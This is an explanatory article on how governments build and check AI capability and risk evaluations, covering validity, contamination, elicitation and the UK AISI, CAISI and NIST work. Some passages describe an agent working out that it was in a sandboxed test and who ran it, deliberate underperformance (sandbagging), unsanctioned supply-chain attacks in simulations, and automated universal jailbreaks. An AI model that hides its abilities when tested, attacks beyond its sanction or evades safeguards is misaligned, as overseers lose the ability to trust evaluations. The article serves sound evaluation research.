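# Government measurement science for AI safety: how capability and risk evaluations are built, checked and shared

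## What measurement science means and which governments are building it

Government measurement science for AI is the attempt by public bodies to turn tests of advanced AI models into measurements that other laboratories can check and repeat. These are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since late 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several other governments have set up offices to study or test such models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Officials and companies want the results before they decide how to release a model and what protections to add.

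For that decision they need to know what a score measures, how wrong it could be, and whether another laboratory would get the same one. Metrologists, who study measurement, have long had methods for answering these questions about length, mass and temperature, but AI testers are still working theirs out. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that in many evaluations the testers do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurement is valid. The three wrote it for the US government's AI testing centre, which was then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

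### What a measurement needs

A clinical thermometer has all the parts of a mature measurement. The quantity being measured is body temperature. The thermometer measures it indirectly, usually through the electrical resistance of a small sensor, and converts that signal into degrees. Calibration justifies the conversion. A technician puts the thermometer in surroundings of known temperature, notes how far the reading is off, and corrects for the difference.

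The known temperatures come from reference materials, substances with a stable and well-established property. Pure gallium, for example, melts just below 30 °C in any laboratory. The technician's own equipment needs checking too, so the workshop compares its standard with one at a national laboratory, which ties its own standard to the kelvin, the international unit of temperature. Metrologists call this unbroken chain of comparisons traceability. It lets nurses in Leeds and Osaka compare readings without testing their thermometers against each other.

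Every link in the chain adds some error, so a proper result includes its uncertainty, such as 38.3 °C, give or take 0.1, with about 95% confidence. If a hospital isolates patients at 38.0 °C, that result is precise enough to act on. With an uncertainty of 0.5, it would not be, because the patient's true temperature could be below 38.0. Similarly, a government that wants to act when a model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability needs a measurement precise enough to show whether the model has crossed it.

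### The parts of an AI evaluation

An evaluation gives an AI model tasks under a stated procedure and scores the results by fixed rules. It has five parts. The items are the individual questions or tasks. The prompt is the text that instructs the model. The model is a particular version with particular settings. The tools are the programs the model may operate, such as a command line or a web browser. The scoring rule turns the model's output into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule that others can reuse.

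The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has used tests ranging from very simple to elaborate, which AISI's *Blog* describes briefly. In the simpler tests, testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. The more elaborate ones test an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools to complete a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a common cyber test, the agent has to find a string of characters hidden behind a security flaw, and a program checks the string. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent can safely attempt a whole attack, step by step, on a simulated computer network.

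Testers keep a transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. Some answers, such as a laboratory protocol, have no single correct wording to check against. Human experts can grade these, or testers can use an autograder, a second AI model that grades the answers.

A score depends on this whole arrangement, not only on the model. Testers can raise it by improving the prompts or tools, which they call elicitation. They can also raise it by allowing more test-time compute, the computation a model may use on a task during the test. When UK AISI raised the usual compute caps, this changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and the apparent speed of progress across the field. AI testers have no agreed point at which a score counts as settled.

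### Which parts of metrology AI testing has

The most obvious gap is that "cyber capability" has no unit, and the percentage of tasks solved does not supply one. Suppose a test has ten easy items and ten hard ones. Model A solves all the easy items and two hard ones, for a score of 60%. Model B solves six easy items and no hard ones, for 30%, so A looks twice as capable. If twenty more easy items are added and each model solves them at the same rate as the first ten, A rises to 80% and B to 45%. A's score is now less than 1.8 times B's, although neither model has changed.

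Time horizon is the nearest thing the field has to a unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, made the measure well known. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. A common form of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

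where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is one half. For an 80% success rate, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so with β = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With β = 0.5 the 80% horizon shrinks to under four minutes. A horizon without its success rate therefore means little.

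A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though the model may take seconds or all night. The figure also depends on which people the testers timed and which tasks they chose, so an hour on one set of tasks may not equal an hour on another. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, but it described its set of tasks as narrow.

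That doubling makes measurement harder, because the object being measured keeps changing. Gallium's melting point is constant, but AI companies replace their models within months, and a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Reference materials are therefore scarce. The best candidate may be an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its internal parameters so that anyone can store it and run it unchanged. Two laboratories could test the same stored model and compare their scores. Matching scores would show that the laboratories test alike, but would not establish traceability, because neither score would be tied to a common unit.

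The AI system being tested can also respond to the test. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which its staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite the staff's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because the model could then behave differently. The worst case is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The experiment shows that an agent can gather clues that could reveal a test, but it gives no evidence that the agent altered its results.

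Some AI safety measurements can be calibrated. UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team knew which models were underperforming on purpose and another team had to find them. The known answer served the same purpose as the melting gallium. "Cyber capability" as a whole has no known answer to check against, short of real attacks.

AI testing is closest to ordinary metrology when it states uncertainty. Testers can repeat a run to see how much the score moves, which tells them about its reliability, or how consistent the result is across repetitions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement laboratory and CAISI's parent, summarises its document AI 800-3 as arguing that evaluations become more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Yet some presentations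 of benchmark results omit error bars altogether, as Keller and colleagues note. Error bars also cover only the sources of variation that the evaluator chose to include, and repeating a test makes the score more precise without correcting for items that measure the wrong thing.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Government testers measure different properties of a model, and the same score can mean opposite things depending on the property. Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and safeguard tests measure how well protections such as refusal training and filters stop it from giving harmful help.

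| Kind of test | How testers set it up | An example from UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good prompts and tools, ample compute, a clear instruction to succeed | A simulated multi-step cyber-attack, which GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete from end to end |
| Propensity | An ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave, run many times | Simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models |
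| Safeguards | Determined attempts to get harmful help past the protections | An automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a system's protections across many requests |

Confusing capability, propensity and safeguards produces errors in both directions. If a model refuses a dangerous question in a capability test, the scorer records a failure, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, which someone could still obtain by getting past the refusal. A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way, and the result holds only for situations like those the testers built. A safeguard's weakest point matters more than its average performance because an attacker can keep looking for that point.

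Some protections blur the division. A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the safeguard is the model's lack of the capability. UK AISI assessed this approach for open-weight protein models in October 2026. The filtering was effective and selective, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the model's parameters can do. A low capability score before fine-tuning would therefore have overstated the protection.

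Testers can also measure a model's effect on the person using it. This effect, called uplift, is the increase in what someone can accomplish with the model compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the model. The method is still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft that invites public comment.

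### CAISI's open questions

Keller and colleagues published a list of measurement questions that CAISI regards as open. They call it an initial selection, but of these bodies' documents, it is the fullest official statement of what measurement science would have to provide.

The first concern is validity. Developers claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Here, mathematical reasoning is the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that ability. Psychologists coined the term for tests of intelligence and personality. CAISI wants to know how evaluators can establish validity, how they should make a vague idea like "AI-driven productivity" measurable, and which test designs can distinguish a model's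 best or worst performance from its average. For misuse, the best performance may matter most, since one success can be enough for an attacker. A firm that wants a dependable assistant cares more about the average and the worst.

The next question is whether a result generalises, or holds outside the test. Generalisation to the real world is called external validity. CAISI asks how far results in one domain carry over to another, whether measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how well tests before a model's release predict its risks and effects afterwards. Governments depend heavily on the last of these because they test models before release to learn what will happen after it.

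A benchmark score may shift with the wording of the prompt. It may also be too high because the model's training data included the test items or close copies, which is more likely once a benchmark is published. CAISI asks how evaluators can detect such overlap and when they can rely on AI graders. It also asks whether a model's written reasoning or its hidden activations (the numbers computed inside the network) could give better measurements than its answers alone.

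To interpret a score, evaluators need to identify and communicate every source of uncertainty in their set-up. They also need baselines. The accuracy of an AI diagnostic tool means little without knowing how expert physicians do on the same cases, and perhaps how physicians do when using the tool. Comparing results raises further questions, such as how to combine conflicting benchmarks and whether ranking several models should require a different procedure from testing one. Interpretation also depends on reporting, and Keller and colleagues observe that reports from developers and researchers often leave out details that readers need to assess validity.

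CAISI's remaining questions concern measurement in real-world settings. Evaluators often neglect what happens after a model's release. CAISI is looking for reproducible experiments on real outcomes, such as whether AI can help people carry out realistic biological laboratory work. It wants methods to measure how safeguards causally affect these outcomes, and to track long exchanges between people and AI systems, where no single answer decides the result. It also asks how to involve users, subject experts and the public in assessments.

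CAISI starts with a more basic question, whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The list does not include units, reference materials or traceability. That order makes sense. People made useful thermometers long before anyone defined the kelvin, by marking fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water, but they first had to establish that their instruments responded to heat rather than to something else, such as air pressure.

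### The institutions

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By February 2024 UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. In May 2024 it published its first technical results, which covered models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and their safeguards. It had also publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

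The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside NIST, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged.

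The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dinner (2026) describes the order's effect on NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. In US government documents from that autumn on, "SI" means AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out the risk of confusion, since researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task.

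The centre was renamed between July and 12 October 2026, most probably in the two weeks after the order. UK AISI still named CAISI as its partner in a joint assessment in July. NIST's general AI page had been retitled *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September, the day after the order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name CAISSI on 12 October, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the centre issued guidance under that name on 16 October. The inference that the order caused the renaming rests on the timing and the wording.

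The centre's formal tasks barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, it is a regulator, responsible for applying the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models.

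These bodies, with counterparts in countries including Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met that November in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was using its present name by February 2026. Its members run joint tests and try to agree on methods. They have published a list of key evaluation practices and the questions they have not settled, and UK AISI reported that they met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

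## Whether a test measures the risk it is meant to measure

Suppose a company tells a government tester that its new model would not help a novice break into a small firm's network. Nobody can check that claim directly without letting novices attack real firms. Testers have to measure something else, usually performance on a set of tasks, and infer from the score whether the claim is true. Each such substitution rests on an assumption, and testers can't tell from the score whether the assumption is false, so they have to check it separately.

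### From the harm to the score

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, with what resources, against whom and by what route. For example, the attacker could be a novice with no security training who has a laptop, a subscription to the model and a month of free evenings. The novice could try to copy the client files of a thirty-person accountancy firm by breaking into a server that hasn't been updated for a year. Testers assume that real attackers would take this route. Some would instead phone an employee and talk them out of a password, or buy a stolen one, and a test built around the server provides no evidence about those attacks.

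Testers use the threat model to work out which abilities the attack needs. Along the server route, an attacker must find the firm's internet-facing machines, recognise a flaw in one of them, obtain code that exploits it, move on to the machine with the client files, and recover whenever a step fails. The AI model would have to supply whatever abilities the novice lacks, and testers assume they know which ones those are. But they might, for example, focus on the AI model's ability to write exploit code when code for the flaw is already free online and most beginners give up because they cannot interpret an error message.

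Evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for these abilities, often capture-the-flag exercises. They assume that the tasks require the same abilities as the attack and little else. An exercise whose instructions name the vulnerable program does not test whether the model can find that program. An exercise from a student competition may depend on a puzzle that an attacker would not encounter at an accountancy firm.

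Testers who use a scoring rule assume that a pass shows the ability and a fail shows its absence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites agent tests in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. For the company's claim, a false fail matters more. An agent may break into the server but fail the test because it reports the hidden string in the wrong format. An all-or-nothing rule also gives no credit to an agent that completes nine of ten steps, even though the novice might manage the tenth.

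Finally, someone draws a conclusion from the score. Suppose the model solves 2 of 40 exercises, and the company concludes that it would not help a novice carry out an attack. The company is assuming that results on the exercises apply to real firms, and that results for a model working alone apply to a person working with it. The second assumption is the bigger one, because a model that cannot complete an attack may still explain every error message to someone who keeps trying.

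The company claims that its model lacks an ability. Showing this takes a better test than showing that a model has an ability, because a poor test can make a capable model fail. If a model completes a realistic attack without cheating, it has the ability, whatever else is wrong with the test. But if it fails, it may lack the ability, or there may be a fault at any step between the threat model and the score.

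Caban offers a rough way to think about how such faults accumulate. For tests of agents he writes

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

where the terms on the right stand for the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users or surroundings, and of the scoring. If these lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 of the validity remains. Caban calls this a heuristic, and nobody has a unit for measuring the losses. Errors can also cancel, as when leaked answers raise a score and refusals lower it. The total then looks plausible for the wrong reasons.

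### What counts as evidence of validity

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. To check it in a test of attack capability, testers can list the steps of the attack, have specialists match each item to a step, and look for steps with no items. Where the items came from also matters. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses benchmarks that borrow questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers.

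The tests used across a whole field can miss the same risks. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the model capabilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned the reliability of their performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

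Testers need evidence from other tests to establish construct validity. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should also be closer to each other than to rankings from tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. For example, a network intrusion test should rank models more like another intrusion test does than like a history exam does.

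In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to public benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed they measured, then calculated how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed within and between groups. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

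Many benchmarks with the same safety label ranked models differently. Correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative among benchmarks for refusal, among those for bias and among those for detecting unsafe content. Capability benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked models similarly even when their labels differed. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the scores gave little evidence that reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities.

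Desai and colleagues analysed reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or autograder) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they compared only autograded benchmarks with all the rest, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

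The clearest single case is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that misreads the passage. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on the other bias benchmarks. The method can also support a benchmark's label. For example, a benchmark of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) fitted its own group far better than any capability group.

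Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct properties. They did not control for general ability, which may raise all the capability scores together and hide real differences. They also used only single-exchange tasks, so their results do not cover agents on cyber ranges. Cyber testers could still use the same check. If an intrusion test ranks models exactly as a general coding test does, its score adds little information specific to intrusion.

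Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome. To measure it, testers have to record scores first and outcomes afterwards. For example, they could score ten models on the intrusion test, let novices use each model in a controlled trial, and see whether the higher-scoring models helped them more.

Testers can gather evidence for external validity by making the test more realistic in stages (unfamiliar software, active defenders, an untidy network) and checking whether the result holds. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the member governments of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advise evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence of external validity.

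Simulated people are a weak substitute for real ones. Caban describes an experiment on customer-service tasks that compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Tests that replace human novices with simulated ones are likely to produce similar distortions. More generally, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warned governments that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's performance or risks in real use.

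### Baselines, leaked items and test difficulty

The choice of people for a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. If security professionals solve 60% of the intrusion tasks, a model that solves 10% looks weak. If novices with a search engine solve none, the same model may offer them something they could not get elsewhere. The company's claim is about novices, so novices are the right baseline.

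Human baselines can also be inaccurate. If ten novices try a task and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because ten people who each had a 26% chance would all fail about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Volunteers paid for an afternoon may also try less hard than a criminal who expects to profit. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had any human baseline.

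A test is contaminated when its items appear in the model's training data. The model can then recall answers it was expected to work out. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of them had learned the published set. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Even without contamination, techniques can become fitted to a benchmark because researchers keep the ones that raise its score.

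Contamination raises the score on a misuse test, so it would make the company's model look more dangerous. Recall is sometimes the danger itself, because a model that has memorised an attack on an old flaw can pass it on to a novice attacking a system where that flaw was never fixed. Contamination is most misleading when testers want to know how a model would handle an unfamiliar network, or whether a new version is better than the last.

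The usual remedy is to keep test questions private. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, built the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark has 600 expert-curated questions, which Scale withholds so that models have not seen them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model scored about 67%, so the benchmark can still distinguish between models.

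NIST has gone further with a programme it launched in July 2026. Outside specialists supply original test data and NIST runs models on the data in a sequestered environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, are not misuse tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautioned against reading much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

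A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to separate models. Desai and colleagues treated a benchmark as saturated, and excluded it, if the gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. While a model fails easy intrusion exercises, testers have some reason to think that it could not guide a novice through a harder attack. Once every leading model passes them, the exercises no longer support that conclusion, but a pass does not show that the model could breach a defended firm.

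A test can also be too hard. If no model has yet finished a cyber range, an all-or-nothing score is zero both for a model that cannot start and for one that fails at the last step. Testers would get no warning before a model first succeeds.

### How often benchmarks meet these standards

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of this question. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined what its benchmark measures, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

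| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where papers defined the concept they were testing, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. People define "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to trust the large differences in the table, but not the exact figures.

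*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) covered only risks that their creators had specified in advance, for example by trying a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks, and 2 looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Pass rates were the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%). Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

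A pass rate says little about how much harm will follow, and Yu and colleagues suggest weighting it by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which look like fairly similar results. But sexual requests were over a hundred times more common in a collection of real conversations. The formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001 for self-harm and 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.)

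The weighting makes sense for everyday harms but suits the accountancy firm less well, because a determined attacker will ask for help however rare such requests are among ordinary users. It also leaves out severity, so a rare request that could lead to a catastrophe would get almost no weight.

Scoring has also been little examined. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 did not report how much their graders agreed beyond chance. He picked the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the share can't be generalized to the whole field. Bean and colleagues covered conference papers and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. None of these counts include tests that governments keep private, which could be better or worse.

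### The procedure in NIST AI 800-2

The US government's fullest guidance on these choices is the voluntary NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network still cited that draft in July 2026, when it built its own guidance on the practices, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by mid-October.

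CAISI wants evaluators to start by writing down their objective, including how someone will use the result and what construct they are measuring (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). In the running example, an official might use the result to decide whether the company should add protections before release. That decision needs a more specific construct than "cyber capability", such as the ability to get from a small firm's public internet address to its file server within ten hours, using standard tools and no human help. The Network, whose advice on definitions adopts much of Bean and colleagues' checklist, recommends also stating what the construct leaves out.

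Evaluators next choose a benchmark and record whether it measures the construct directly or is a proxy. A set of capture-the-flag exercises would be a proxy, while a cyber range that copies a small office network would come closer to a direct measure. For proxies, the Network recommends using threat models and subject experts to argue that the benchmark is related to the risk. It also recommends having people read the test items where possible.

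The protocol is the full set of operating procedures, from the wording of prompts to the number of attempts. CAISI's principles for the protocol can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes results comparable, but it may underrate a model that works better with another prompt. The Network addresses this by keeping the scoring identical in all cases and letting the prompts vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Internet access is harder to settle, because a real novice would have it, but a model with access may look up the answer to a published exercise.

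The last step is to report the results. CAISI recommends that evaluators state the uncertainty, consider publishing results item by item, and keep their claims within the scope of the test. The company's statement might then become: "The model worked alone for up to ten hours on each of three simulated office networks and did not reach the file server in any of 30 attempts. The test included no human users, no phishing and no active defenders." An official could act on this statement without mistaking it for the original claim.

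The procedure cannot restore the original claim, because automated benchmarks suit structured, checkable tasks and work less well when a person is involved. The Network excludes uplift studies and agent tests from its guidance and refers readers elsewhere. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 14 leading models, based on more than 500 benchmark runs. It recommends that CAISI make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability, including whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. An expert can spot a confident but wrong suggestion and ask again, while a novice may follow it for a week, so two models with the same score could give a novice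 very different amounts of help.

### Whether prediction is enough

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a benchmark only had to predict outcomes. An insurer can price a policy using anything that predicts claims, without knowing why it does. Similarly, if models that scored high on some odd set of puzzles were later involved in more computer break-ins, a government could act on the scores without knowing what they measure. The Network accepts the prediction of real outcomes as one of the grounds for choosing a benchmark.

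The argument is sound where outcomes are frequent and well recorded. A firm that uses a model for customer service can compare benchmark scores with complaints over thousands of calls. Computer break-ins at small firms are also frequent, but the records are poor. A victim may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, and nobody counts failed attempts.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties with self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports from manufacturers, but the counts do not account for how far the cars drove. A company with more cars on the road can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Similarly, a popular AI model could be used in more attacks than an obscure one while giving each attacker less help.

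Rare outcomes are harder still to measure, even with perfect records. If a severe event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing none in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Lin and colleagues likewise say that establishing differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, while one of the better studies they discuss covered 7.14 million.

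Cars will eventually drive those miles. Governments test models to prevent the first AI-assisted biological attack, and they have no comparable series of attacks to learn from.

One way to check a test is to see whether its scores predict intermediate outcomes, such as how far novices get in a controlled trial. A test that passes this check deserves more trust than one that does not. But using the trial's results to judge the risk of a catastrophe requires an argument that the trial includes the steps that stop real attackers, which is a question about the construct. The scores may also fail to predict outcomes for the next model, particularly if its developer has trained it to do well on the test, and testers who do not know why the scores were predictive cannot tell when this will happen.

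## Finding out how much a model can do

A test can measure the right ability and still understate it. The company's model may have solved only 2 of 40 intrusion exercises because it is bad at breaking into computers, or because it used up its allowance of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), refused half the exercises, or lost access to its command line through a software fault. The 5% score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and an attacker with more time or money than the tester might get much better results from the same model.

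Testers treat most capability scores as lower bounds, because a genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while a model that fails might succeed with a better set-up. The bound is uncertain, since a model may get lucky and do better in one run than it would on average. Testers can also push a score above what any real user would get, for example by telling the model whenever its answer is wrong.

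### The settings that change a score

Prompts and tools are the most familiar settings. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists prompts that ask a model to plan or to break a task into parts, and tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. Testers can also put the model in a scaffold, a program that runs it in a loop and organises its work, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's answers. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

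Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can set how much effort the models put into it. According to the Network, more effort generally helps, but it costs more and the benefit depends on the subject. Beyond a certain point, more effort can also stop helping. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions from many academic fields, had reportedly peaked at that level.

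The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This figure, called pass@10, is appropriate for an attacker who can fail without being noticed and knows at once when an attempt has worked. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, may not know which to follow, so pass@10 would overstate how much the model had helped.

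McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, also compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. Switching to ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse.

In the same study, models could resubmit answers up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Even the 9 points may overstate the gain, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback on correctness is realistic for a novice attacking a server, who can see whether the exploit worked, but less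 so for open-ended expert advice.

Evaluators should leave safeguards on when measuring what an ordinary subscriber can get from a model. To find out what the model could do for someone who defeats its safeguards, they need a version without them or a jailbreak. The Network asks evaluators to record which approach they chose, why, and any jailbreaks they tried. Refusals can otherwise go unnoticed in an average score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use.

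Finally, the tester may be running a damaged copy of the model. Hosting companies often store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save money, which can reduce its ability. A bug in the software that runs the model, or a mistake in the template that formats its messages, can do the same. The Network suggests trying a few items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, but this catches only severe faults. A model whose success rate had fallen from 80% to 50% would still have about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five items right.

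Testers then have to decide which failures to repair. METR's guidelines (March 2024) separate "spurious" failures from "real" bottlenecks. A crashed tool would be spurious, while losing track of a long plan would be a real bottleneck. Testers may fix spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes. They should try hard to reduce real bottlenecks on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. Otherwise, a tester could help the model past each obstacle until the score measured the tester's skill.

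### UK AISI's protocol and the three-way split

UK AISI wrote its protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025 because its teams were running them in different ways and could not easily build on each other's results. The protocol is a checklist with three aims: scientific rigour, shared knowledge and craft. For rigour, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. To share knowledge, they report results in a common format, including the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The craft involves looking for glaring failures, checking that the model is using its tools properly, and working through the prompting techniques that might help. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

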